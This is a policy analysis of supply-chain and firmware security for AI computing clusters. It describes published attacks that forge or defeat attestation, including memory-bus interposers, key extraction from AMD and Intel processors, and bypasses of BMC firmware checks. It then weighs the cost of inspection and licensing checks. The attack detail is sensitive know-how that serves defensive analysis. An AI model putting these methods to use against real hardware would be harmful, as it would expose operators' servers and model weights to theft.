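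Investigations of real break-ins would help too. If investigators traced 95 of 100 data center intrusions to known flaws, stolen passwords or dishonest staff, implants could explain at most five. Many break-ins are never clearly explained, and victims rarely publish the details, so requiring them to report the cause to the licensing agency would be valuable even if the reports stayed secret. A few confirmed implants in AI servers would be enough to overturn the current view.

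### How AI changes the balance

AI is making firmware flaws much easier to find. Google's AI-based review system discovered the EDK II flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working from the code alone. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times, and auditors and automated testing projects had examined it, without finding the flaw. Anthropic's models have also found many other flaws that are ten or twenty years old, and one that is 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

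There is a lot of firmware left to search. The security company Binarly (2026) measured about 8.9 million lines of code in a BMC's firmware and 7.1 million in a laptop's start-up firmware. The same method gave 6.5 million for a standard build of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that thousands of programmers maintain.

Defenders can also use AI to fix flaws. Anthropic's model wrote a fix for EDK II and tests for it. But getting new firmware onto machines is slower. More than six months after Google's discovery, many server makers had yet to deliver the new firmware. In the meantime, anyone, including attackers, could learn from the advisory where to look. If AI finds flaws faster than manufacturers can ship fixes, more servers will arrive with publicly known flaws, and attackers will have even less need for implants.

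Once AI has helped manufacturers remove most of the old mistakes, a spy service will find fewer easy ways in, and using an implant or a corrupt employee may become worth the trouble. That may already be true for a cluster with no outside connection, because an attacker abroad can't reach its flawed firmware over the internet.

For now, the evidence supports a license that addresses firmware weaknesses first at every cluster. Known flaws, missing updates and exposed BMCs are common, attackers have exploited them, and an operator can check for all of them without taking anything apart. Searching for implants makes most sense at the clusters states would most want to break into, and in the parts whose makers the operator knows least about.

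## Whether attestation can be defeated

Attestation is the quickest way to find out which firmware every device in a cluster is running, which an operator has to know to find weak firmware. There is disagreement about how much a passed check proves. NVIDIA says it proves that an accelerator is genuine and runs authentic firmware. But academic researchers have made unprotected or altered machines pass attestation checks, in one case with equipment that cost less than 50 euros and in others with software alone.

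An attestation pass can be wrong because someone forged the signed report or because the root of trust accepted firmware it should have rejected. It can also be correct but misleading if the manufacturer lost control of its signing keys or built in a backdoor.

### Forged reports from the memory bus

Most of the forgeries target confidential computing, which prevents a server's owner from reading a program that a customer runs on it. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs a report that the protection is on. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. An AI company that rents a cluster might refuse to send its model weights until it receives such a report.

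In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Cost | Processors affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Third-generation Intel Xeon and AMD servers, with DDR4 memory | Read and changed protected memory; altered AMD virtual machines still passed attestation |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Obtained an SGX attestation key |
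| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Obtained an Intel key that can sign SGX and TDX reports, and other secret keys from an AMD virtual machine |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer can't decrypt the memory but can learn to recognize certain values. The researchers used those values to work out Intel's keys. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes, while the server version can cover a terabyte.

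In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a server that was fully up to date according to Intel's own status check. They could then use the key to sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, which made the threat easier to dismiss.

Chuang and colleagues then attacked the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer verifies a Blackwell server with two signed reports, one from the Intel processor and one from the accelerator. The accelerator's signing key depends on a secret inside the chip, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), and the team did not extract that key. Instead, they presented a report from a genuine accelerator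 in another computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while the AI program ran unprotected. This worked because the forged processor report had removed the only reliable link between the accelerator and the machine it was supposed to be in.

Thiergart and colleagues count this dependence on the host processor among the gaps in current products. They want accelerators to control memory isolation and code checks themselves, whereas Blackwell relies on the host processor for both. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that works without a trusted host processor, but warn that manufacturers need years to develop such features.

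An operator checking its own new racks is harder to deceive than a distant customer. It has the factory's list of accelerators, and the identity in a report borrowed from elsewhere would not be on that list. Network cards, switches and BMCs have their own keys, which none of the three attacks compromised. NVIDIA's DGX B300 servers use Xeon 6 processors, but its large racks use its own processors, which the researchers did not test. The risk is greatest for a licensing agency that accepts reports over the internet, because a dishonest operator has unlimited physical access to its own servers.

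### Physical attacks fall outside the guarantee

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and none for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how existing chips encrypt memory, so it could not easily have done more for those chips.

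The vendors' decision to exclude attacks that require physical access is reasonable for a server in a guarded data center, although KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, points out that maintenance staff or a government could get that access. The exclusion is much less reasonable for a server in transit, because it leaves physical tampering during shipping outside the guarantee. The Hacker News (2025) names a supply-chain attack as one way to install WireTap's interposer.

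Vendors can also release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope, as AMD did in December 2025 with firmware against a different physical attack on its security processor, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The lasting remedy is memory encryption that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data, which requires new processors. WireTap's discoverers also proposed faster memory connections, according to SecurityWeek. Until those processors are available, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in a secure place. Similarly, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would assure customers that their virtual machine runs in a real data center. An operator can easily keep a list of its own processors, but the list protects the operator only if nobody copied the processors' keys before delivery.

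### Forgeries without opening the server

Attacks that need no physical access are harder to dismiss, because confidential computing is supposed to withstand them. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, forged AMD attestation reports while controlling only the motherboard's firmware and the software that manages virtual machines. AMD's design treats both as untrusted. It uses a small security processor to set up the protection, and depends on that processor's writes reaching memory. The researchers diverted some of those writes, so the protection started in a faulty state. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for the affected Zen 5 products. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, found another way to misdirect the same processor.

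A firmware update can't repair the damage once an attacker has a chip's root secret. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, so that a thief who breaks into old firmware can't sign reports for newer versions. For version v, the chip starts from

value for version v = root secret hashed 255 − v times

Version 20 receives the root secret hashed 235 times, and version 19 receives it hashed 236 times. Anyone with version 20's value can compute version 19's by hashing once more, but nobody can compute version 20's value from version 19's. The scheme assumes the root secret stays hidden.

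Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a 2021 server processor. With it, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. The attack needs no special equipment. An attacker only has to be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which Shen and Qin did through the BMC. AMD had protected the secret against reading but not against writing, and the researchers found two ways to exploit this.

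According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, a 2021 firmware fix blocks the first step of the attack. But an attacker who controls the stored firmware can reinstall a version from before the fix, and the chip's unchangeable start-up code will accept it. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that no further action was necessary, because their attack depends on a flaw that was already public. This answer is inadequate because AMD designed the scheme to stay secure even if old firmware is broken. New AI clusters are unlikely to contain Milan processors, but second-hand servers may.

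In 2026, Intel's researchers found flaws in reference code for the TPM, the security chip behind platform certificates. Chipmakers can build this code into their own products. One flaw could let an attacker with administrator rights obtain a credential for a false TPM key and then fake reports with it. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, published in August, lists fixed firmware, but the only AMD server processors it covers are small models such as the EPYC 4004. AI servers often have a separate TPM from another company, so buyers should ask that company whether its chip contains the flawed code and, if it does, insist on the fix before delivery.

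### Roots of trust that let altered firmware through

In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had found in how its BMCs check new firmware. That September, Binarly showed that an attacker could bypass the fix by changing a table in the update file. The table tells the BMC which parts of the firmware to check, so the attacker could make the BMC check clean data and run something else. Binarly also found a second, similar flaw that let altered firmware past the hardware root of trust on a newer Supermicro board.

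The attacker needs administrator access to the BMC, which a thief with the server and its factory password would have. The check relied on the firmware file's own description of what to check. Supermicro issued new firmware and said it knew of no attacks. Whether attestation would reveal such a change depends on what the device measures. A hash of everything stored would differ from the reference value, but a hash of only the parts named in a doctored table might match it.

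Cisco made a more basic mistake with its Trust Anchor module, which checks the start-up code in many of its routers, switches and firewalls. A root of trust should be unchangeable, but Cisco built this one from a reconfigurable logic chip that loaded its settings from unprotected memory. In May 2019 the security company Red Balloon disclosed that an attacker with full control of a device could rewrite those settings and switch off the check permanently. Red Balloon combined this flaw with another in a router's web interface to show that the attack could work over a network. Cisco released fixes, but some required staff to reprogram the chip on site, and a failed attempt could make the device unusable.

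For some bypasses, customers can check whether a server has been repaired. AMD processors once failed to check signatures properly on microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor, so an attacker with administrator rights could load a malicious version. AMD says the attestation report shows whether a server has the fix, but on a Milan processor, anyone with the root secret could forge that confirmation.

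Computer makers can also fail to switch on a working protection. In March 2026 a researcher said he had extracted a master key from Gemini Lake, an old Intel chip for cheap computers. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access and was using an outdated machine without the write protection that computer makers should switch on at the end of production. A buyer's staff can test for that setting when the machines arrive.

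### Leaked signing keys

If a maker's signing key leaks, the root of trust can work correctly and still accept an attacker's firmware. In 2023 a ransomware gang stole data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published it when the company did not pay. The security firm Binarly found that the data included firmware update signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard makes the processor check the first firmware it runs against a key that the computer maker permanently fixed in the hardware, so MSI could not replace the leaked Boot Guard keys in computers it had already sold.

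In July 2024 Binarly disclosed PKfail, a Secure Boot weakness caused by carelessness rather than theft. AMI had supplied its customers with a test key labelled as untrusted, which they were supposed to replace with their own, but many shipped products that still used it. The private half of one such key had ended up in a public code repository, and more than 200 models from companies including Dell, Intel and Supermicro relied on that key. Someone with administrator rights or physical access to one of these machines could use it to make Secure Boot accept malicious start-up code. The fix is to replace the key, through a firmware update or by hand.

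Attestation would catch firmware signed with MSI's stolen keys, because its new hash would match no official manifest, unless the thief also had the key for signing manifests. Makers therefore have good reason to keep the firmware-signing and manifest-signing keys apart. Attestation could miss PKfail on a new machine, because the maker shipped the test key itself and might record it as the correct value. Inspectors would have to compare the installed key with a published list of bad keys, which takes seconds.

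### The H20 dispute

An accusation that a manufacturer deliberately put a backdoor in its own product is the hardest to test. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

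NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also have no kill switches or spyware, and that building these in would be a gift to hackers. Both sides had other interests at stake, since China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there.

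A Chinese buyer could have checked several parts of the allegation:

- **Identity and firmware:** where the H20 supports attestation, its report would show whether it was genuine and ran the firmware NVIDIA had released.
- **Hidden radios:** photographs and X-rays of the board could reveal a tracker or an extra transmitter.
- **Contact with the outside:** an accelerator normally communicates through its server, so the buyer could record all traffic leaving the server, or cut the connection and see whether the accelerator still worked.

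None of this could prove NVIDIA's denial true. A shutdown circuit might stay inactive during the test because nobody sent the command that triggers it, and attestation would accept backdoored firmware if NVIDIA itself had released it. To rule out a hidden circuit, the buyer would need NVIDIA's design and a way to compare it with the finished chip. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved research problem, and they describe untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for any check that depends on a chip's own security features. They want chipmakers to adopt open, heavily reviewed designs for those features.

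The denial therefore rests mostly on NVIDIA's reputation and on how much it would lose if someone found a backdoor, though the accusation has even less support. For a buyer who doubts the denial, the remedy is the same as for a hidden Trojan: isolating the cluster so that no outside command can reach it.

Operators can also create a kill switch by accident. If software withholds the model's weights until NVIDIA's online service approves each accelerator, NVIDIA could stop the cluster by revoking certificates, and a government with power over NVIDIA could force it to. An operator can avoid this by running its own verifier and letting its staff decide how to respond to a revocation.

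### Access in transit and access in operation

A thief alone with a server in a warehouse can open it and run any software on it for hours, but it holds no weights to steal. A technician in a working data center may have only minutes, with colleagues nearby, but the server's memory is full of weights and live keys. Interposers are worrying because an attacker can install one while alone with the server and use it after the weights are loaded. The Battering RAM interposer does nothing suspicious until someone flips a switch, according to The Hacker News (2025), so it could be installed during shipping, pass the start-up tests and become active months later.

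| What happened before delivery | What a check before commissioning would find |
|---|---|
| Someone left an interposer on a memory module | Nothing in the signed reports, but a look at the memory slots could reveal it |
| Someone copied the processor's attestation key and removed the interposer | Probably nothing, unless a seal shows that the server was open |
| Someone used a flawed BMC check to install altered firmware | A mismatch, if inspectors read the whole memory chip with their own equipment |
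| Someone signed altered firmware with a leaked key | A hash that matches no official manifest |
| The maker shipped a test key | The key, if inspectors compare it with a list of bad ones |
| The maker built in a backdoor | Probably nothing |

The copied key is the worst of these for an operator, because every part and hash in the server is genuine. Someone who has copied the key could later pose as that server and request the model's weights, but would also have to reach the system that releases them. If that system can be reached only from an isolated internal network, a copied key is of little use to anyone outside the building.

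The most dependable way to check firmware is for inspectors to connect their own reader to the memory chips on a sample of boards and compare the contents with the official release, because this does not rely on the device's own report. For processors with the Milan flaw, Shen and Qin recommend also rewriting the memory chip with official firmware, which would remove any code a thief had planted. Doing this to every board in a large delivery would take a lot of labor, so it makes most sense for BMCs and host firmware with known flaws in their signature checks.

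After commissioning, the operator can repeat attestation daily to catch changed firmware, but a new interposer may not show up in any report. Staff therefore need to inspect the memory slots again whenever a technician has opened a server.

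## Cost, delay and the case against a mandate

Daily attestation and inspections after every repair take staff time, and the checks before commissioning can keep billions of dollars' worth of hardware idle. Someone can accept that spies tamper with servers and that these checks would catch some of the tampering, but still think a government shouldn't require the checks.

### The arguments against requiring checks

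Buyers already have good reason to protect their clusters. A company that spends billions of dollars on hardware, and more on the model it trains there, loses a great deal if a rival steals the model's weights, so it should be willing to pay for any check worth its price. Anthropic, for example, limited the data leaving its systems although no law required it to.

Operators also can't comply with a mandate if their suppliers withhold what it requires. NVIDIA decides which of its parts can sign reports, which reference values it publishes and who sees its chip layouts. If a license required an outside laboratory to compare the chips with those layouts, and NVIDIA refused to share them, the operator would have to leave its cluster switched off or buy different hardware.

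Written requirements age quickly, too. Section 889 of a 2018 defense law bars federal agencies from buying telecom equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and some other Chinese companies and, since August 2020 under an interim rule, from contracting with firms that use it. Officials were still revising basic definitions in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026). They proposed, for instance, that "critical technology" should mean anything a system can't work properly without, instead of technology on certain export control lists. NVIDIA released several generations of accelerators in those six years.

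The most common political objection is that delay helps rivals. According to Baker and colleagues, American technology lobbyists have argued in Congress that strict safety rules would hand the country's lead in AI to China. Senior legislators from both parties have since opposed prominent safety proposals. The Chinese government has also retreated from stricter rules, amid discussion there that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

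A bad rule may reduce security. It could create a false sense of safety, as the trade association NDIA feared, and a laboratory that held every accelerator maker's layouts would be an attractive target for spies.

Most of these critics had other rules in mind, such as tests of AI models or bans on Chinese parts. Their arguments apply to hardware checks only if the checks are expensive, slow or hard to update, so the strength of the case against a mandate depends largely on how much the checks cost and how long they take.

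### What two federal bans cost

The best official figures come from two American bans on buying certain electronics. Companies comply with both by checking their records, asking their suppliers and making a formal statement, without opening any servers.

For the part of Section 889 about firms that use banned equipment, the government's analysis in the Federal Register (2020) put the cost to companies at no less than $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. Nearly all of the first-year cost came from one form, which contractors had to fill in with every offer:

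3 hours × $94.76 per hour × 102,792 companies × 378 awards each ≈ $11 billion

The government expected to spend another $11 billion reading the forms. It had too little data to estimate what companies would spend on finding or replacing banned equipment, although this is the work that improves security.

Officials had already planned to let companies make one statement a year in a central database. By May 2026, the official estimate of the paperwork had fallen to about 1.84 million hours a year for almost a million companies (Federal Register, 2026). The 2020 formula implies about 117 million hours. At the 2020 wage, the new estimate comes to roughly $175 million a year, even though it also covers the ban on supplying such equipment. A license for AI clusters could reduce paperwork in the same way by having the maker document each server model once, so operators would report only what differs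 in their own machines.

The 2020 analysis also supported some of the critics, predicting that contractors would pass on their costs and that some would leave the federal market, particularly innovative technology firms with plenty of other customers. Makers of cooling equipment and cables might react the same way to an AI license if clusters were a small part of their business.

Section 5949 of a later defense law bans federal purchases of electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese makers, including SMIC. The ban takes effect on December 23, 2027, five years after the law passed. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) estimates that it will cost companies and the government $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years. Its averages for a single company show where the money goes:

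| Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the rule | $352 |
| A main contractor's search through its products, first year | $1,118 |
| A supplier's search for one product | $380 |
| Replacing a product that the company resells or uses | $50,000 |
| Redesigning a product that the company makes | $325,000 |

A company can cheaply ask where a chip came from, although acting on a bad answer is expensive. The total cost of asking is large because about 275,000 contractors and suppliers would have to do it. Small firms would bear about $352 million of the first-year cost.

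Officials considered requiring evidence such as a hardware bill of materials, but decided against it for now because few electronics companies use such lists and requiring them would raise costs. The decision is one of the best precedents for opponents of a mandate. But it concerned a rule for hundreds of thousands of companies, which sell products ranging from power adapters to fighter jets. An AI license would affect a few dozen large buyers and a handful of server makers, some of which already supply signed component lists.

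Companies that commented on an early version of the rule objected that banned parts can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacture. Some asked for trade secrets to be protected, or for individual purchasing officers to decide when the ban applies. Officials kept the ban but made allowances for suppliers' market power. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, and an agency can obtain a renewable two-year waiver if nothing compliant is available at a reasonable price and the purchase would not endanger national security.

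Neither ban is in its final form. The June 2026 proposal would fold the interim rules for Section 889 into a permanent set of supply-chain rules and would still not require contractors to carry out an audit. Section 5949 needed only a final rule after the February 2026 proposal, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026), but the Council does not appear to have issued it yet.

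### The price of each check for 100,000 accelerators

Neither analysis includes a cost for physical inspection, attestation or any other technical check of an AI cluster, so this section uses a worked example. Suppose an operator orders 100,000 accelerators at $35,000 each, and servers, network and storage bring the total to $50,000 per accelerator. The cluster then costs $5 billion, excluding the building and its power supply. These prices are round assumptions, as are the wages and equipment prices below.

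**Automated attestation.** The cluster fills about 1,389 racks of 72 accelerators. If each rack produces 270 signed reports, as a GB200 rack does, the operator has to check about 375,000 reports. Computers do the checking, so the main expense is the staff who write the software and investigate failures. Ten engineers for a year at $400,000 each would cost $4 million. If one report in a thousand failed and each failure took four hours to explain, the investigations would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

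**Receiving inspection.** Photographing and X-raying 25,000 trays at ten minutes each takes about 4,200 machine-hours. Ten machines at $500,000 each cost $5 million, and two technicians per machine, each at $100 an hour, bring the total to about $5.8 million. The operator can reuse the machines for the next cluster.

**Sealed and escorted transport.** If a truck carries ten racks, the delivery needs 139 trips. Two guards, each paid $75 an hour around the clock for three days, add $10,800 to each trip, or $1.5 million altogether. Good seals cost little by comparison. Air freight from Asia would cost more to guard, but even ten times the $1.5 million would be 0.3 percent of the cluster's price.

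**Destructive sampling.** A laboratory would have to destroy 299 accelerators to have a 95 percent chance of catching an alteration to 1 percent of a cluster's accelerators. The chips alone would cost about $10.5 million. Imaging the lowest layer of an H100 would take one microscope three and a half years. At $100 per microscope-hour, that would cost about $3 million per chip and over $900 million for the whole sample. If the laboratory imaged only the security circuits, and these covered 1 percent of the chip, imaging would take about 13 days and cost about $31,000 per chip, bringing the total with the chips to about $20 million. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out sample preparation and assumes that a 3-nanometer chip takes no longer to image than a 28-nanometer one.

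**Independent firmware review.** Two experts working for ten weeks at $300 an hour cost $240,000. Reviewing all 21 pieces of firmware in NVIDIA's DGX B300 server at that rate would cost about $5 million. At that price, the experts can study only the riskiest code. To read all 8.9 million lines that Binarly counted in one BMC's firmware, each would have to read 11,000 lines an hour. But the maker pays once per release and can share the cost among all its customers, so one operator's share may be small.

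**Accredited manufacture.** No usable price exists for making leading accelerators in an accredited plant, because no such plant was known to make them. Estimates for adding a classified layer to a commercial plant range from $200 million to $5 billion, but they are doubtful. Spread over five million accelerators, that would be $40 to $1,000 each. Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the years it would take to accredit a plant and move production there. Relying on production records instead has no usable price either. Coleman found in 2023 that the Pentagon's plans did not settle what that method would cost or how long it would take.

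| Check | Estimated cost | Share of a $5 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attestation | $4 million | 0.08% |
| Receiving inspection | $5.8 million | 0.12% |
| Sealed and escorted transport | $1.5 million | 0.03% |
| Destructive sampling, security circuits only | $20 million | 0.4% |
| Independent firmware review | $5 million | 0.1% |
| Accredited manufacture | Unknown | Unknown |

The five checks with cost estimates would total about $36 million, or 0.7 percent of the cluster's cost. Even if they cost three times that much, an operator that can buy the cluster could afford them.

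### What waiting costs

Idle hardware can cost far more than the checks themselves. If an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour, then each idle day costs

100,000 accelerators × 24 hours × $2.50 = $6 million

This is 0.12 percent of the price of the cluster, so the direct cost of all five checks equals the cost of six idle days. The operator saves only about $250,000 a day in electricity, assuming each accelerator and its share of the other equipment use 1.5 kilowatts and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company racing to release a model might value a lost day at much more than the rental price.

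Some checks add no delay. Operators normally start with burn-in, running new hardware at full load so that weak parts fail before the real work begins. Attestation can run at the same time, and if a tray fails attestation, only that tray is delayed. Reviewers can examine the firmware before the servers ship, and guarding the shipments need not slow them.

Receiving inspection is different because nobody can X-ray a tray while it is running. If all 25,000 trays arrive together, ten machines take about 17 days to inspect them, so the last trays start burn-in 17 days late. The lost use costs about $104 million, or 18 times as much as the inspection. Buying more machines would save the operator money. With 45 machines, inspection takes about four days, and the extra $17.5 million in equipment avoids $81 million in lost use.

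Laboratory work takes the longest. With 30 microscopes and 13 days per chip, imaging 299 chips takes about 128 days. The first 14 days overlap with burn-in. If the operator has to wait for the remaining 114 days, it loses about $680 million in use, 65 times the price of the destroyed accelerators.

But large clusters rarely arrive all at once. If 10,000 accelerators arrive each week for ten weeks, ten machines can inspect each week's trays in less than two days, which cuts the cost of lost use from $104 million to about $10 million. If the laboratory takes 30 chips from each delivery and has 60 microscopes, enough for two deliveries at a time, the results are ready after 13 days, just before burn-in ends.

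| | One delivery | Ten weekly deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| All five checks | $720 million (14%) | $46 million (0.9%) |
| Without destructive sampling | $121 million (2.4%) | $27 million (0.5%) |

These totals include lost use, with ten inspection machines in every case. The percentages are shares of the cluster's price.

When accelerators arrive in several deliveries, sampling may not detect tampering until some are already in use. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of the accelerators and spread them evenly, testing 30 chips from the first delivery gives only a 26 percent chance of finding one. The chance reaches 95 percent only with the tenth delivery, by which time the first accelerators may have held model weights for two months. The operator could keep weights off the cluster until the last results arrive, but could not use the early deliveries in the meantime. Sampling at the factory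 avoids this choice because the laboratory can start testing months before the first delivery leaves.

Another reason to do more of the work at the factory comes from the officials behind Section 5949, who warn that problems in a chip become much harder to find and fix once it is inside a finished product. A server maker can X-ray a tray before it goes into a rack, while operators would have to take the rack apart first.

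The objection that delay helps rivals is strong against a rule that keeps a finished cluster idle until a laboratory has examined hundreds of chips. It is also strong against requiring accredited plants, because waiting a year for one would cost about $2.2 billion in lost use, nearly half the price of the cluster. It has almost no force against attestation, firmware review and sealed transport, because these add little or nothing to the schedule.

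### Who pays for a theft

If the checks are this cheap, opponents can ask why anyone needs to require them. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 security study, thinks the market will not provide enough security by itself, and argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an AI company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime.

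A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. A check is worth its price if

reduction in the chance of a theft > cost of the check ÷ harm from the theft

Suppose a theft would cost the operator $1 billion and society as a whole, including the operator, $10 billion. Spending $46 million on all five checks makes sense for the operator only if they lower the chance of a theft by at least 4.6 percentage points. For society, a reduction of 0.46 points is enough. If the reduction is 2 points, the operator will sensibly refuse to pay for the checks, even though they would save other people far more than $46 million.

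The harm figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much the checks reduce the risk, but the calculation still shows where a mandate would make a difference. Attestation pays for itself if it lowers the operator's own risk by just 0.4 points, so a careful operator should buy it without a mandate. The gap between the operator's benefit and the public's matters most for the more expensive checks, especially those meant to catch sabotage that would mainly hurt other people.

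Self-interest does not make every operator careful. Some leave their BMCs exposed to the internet, and iLOBleed wiped servers that had not been patched. Companies with $5 billion clusters probably take more care than the average server owner, but there is little public evidence of what they check before switching a cluster on.

Nevo also argues that a company that invests heavily in security by itself falls behind rivals that don't. A rule for all American companies would remove that disadvantage among them, but not against competitors abroad. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries would be more willing to accept limits on AI if each could verify that the others were keeping to them. Until a verifiable agreement exists, a national mandate has to be cheap enough for one country to afford alone. By these estimates, every check except accredited manufacture can be that cheap, as long as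 laboratory work doesn't delay a finished cluster.

Someone can accept both of Nevo's arguments and still oppose a mandate today. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for Security Level 5 now, so that the country could adopt them quickly if AI became important enough to national security. Companies might then use them voluntarily, in return for incentives, or because the law required it. This plan would avoid slowing anyone down in the meantime, but some checks can't be added later. An operator can add a firmware review or a cap on outgoing data to a working cluster, but it can't seal a shipment that has already arrived.

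## What a license could require and who would check

Suppliers need to know the conditions on manufacture and shipping before they build the hardware. An operator must therefore be able to copy a license condition into a purchase contract, and must know in advance who will judge whether it has been met. Most existing proposals leave either the details of the conditions or the choice of judge unspecified.

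### From RAND's benchmarks to a draft standard

RAND's 2024 study sorted 38 ways of stealing model weights into nine groups, one of which was supply-chain attacks. The study set benchmarks for five levels of security, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest. Others have since tried to turn these benchmarks into working rules. NIST's 2026 agenda for a workshop on AI data centers lists a RAND standard for Security Level 3 alongside the SL5 Task Force's work on Level 5.

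Nevo's 2025 plan for the American think tank IFP mostly lists tasks for the government. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from the factory to the data center, including its shipping routes, to find places where someone could tamper with it. The government would consider lists of trusted suppliers, oversight of foreign components, and a reserve of critical parts similar to the national oil reserve. One of two civilian agencies would run sites where experts try to break into AI hardware. But the plan does not specify how an inspector should decide whether a delivery passes.

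The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 from Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to text a regulator could use. It is version 0.1, and no later numbered version seems to have replaced it. It builds on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security measures. Many entries in the catalog leave blanks for the user to fill in, such as what to inspect and how often. The draft fills in some of these blanks, but its hardware rules vary widely in detail.

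| Subject | What the draft asks for | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Accelerators with a root of trust, memory isolation, encrypted links, code checks, attestation and tamper protection | Names each feature |
| Acceptance tests | Tests of memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned code | Names the tests, but gives no sample size |
| Inspection | Techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards | Points to SP 800-161, with no sample size or interval |
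| Authenticity | Lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers | Points to SP 800-161 |
| Supplier inventory | A list of suppliers, their products and their risk levels | Points to SP 800-161, but says what to record |
| Subcontractors | The same security terms all the way down the supply chain | Points to SP 800-161 |

SP 800-161 is NIST's guide to supply-chain risk for organizations of every kind, and each is supposed to adapt it. So an operator that X-rays one board a year and another that X-rays every board could both claim to follow it, and an inspector would have trouble proving either wrong. The draft requires new background checks every 18 months for staff with the least access and every 13 months for those with the most, but it gives no such numbers for hardware.

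Acceptance tests look for design faults, which even a small sample should reveal, so the missing sample size matters mainly for inspection.

The contract terms are the most specific part of the draft, but they take the longest to put into effect. Chip companies have to build the security features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the foundry, so operators need to ask for them while the chip is still being planned. A license rule announced today could not change the accelerators now in production, so it would have to apply to a later generation and let operators use stronger isolation in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether accelerators with all these features will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

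The draft lets the operator's chief security officer or site security manager certify that the building meets rules adapted from those for government intelligence facilities. It lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### What the law requires in December 2026

American law focuses much more on where hardware comes from and where it goes than on whether anyone has tampered with it. The federal purchasing bans on Huawei equipment and certain Chinese chips are based on origin, and Congress may extend this approach to some private data centers.

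An amendment by Representative Cory Mills to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar companies that lease military land from installing or operating data center equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other parts. The ban would cover parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they were made. The Army thinks this could endanger more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). Quesada (2026) reports in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* that American circuit board makers support the amendment, but they would also gain customers from it.

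By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Even if the amendment becomes law, it will not provide a way to detect an implant that someone adds to a board from an approved country while the board is in a warehouse.

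The previous year's defense act deals with AI mainly as something the Pentagon buys and uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on certain AI systems and a requirement to consider the energy needs of data centers on military bases. Section 1513 of the act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers supply-chain risks for the AI it buys. That framework could bind defense contractors, but not a company that builds a cluster for its own use.

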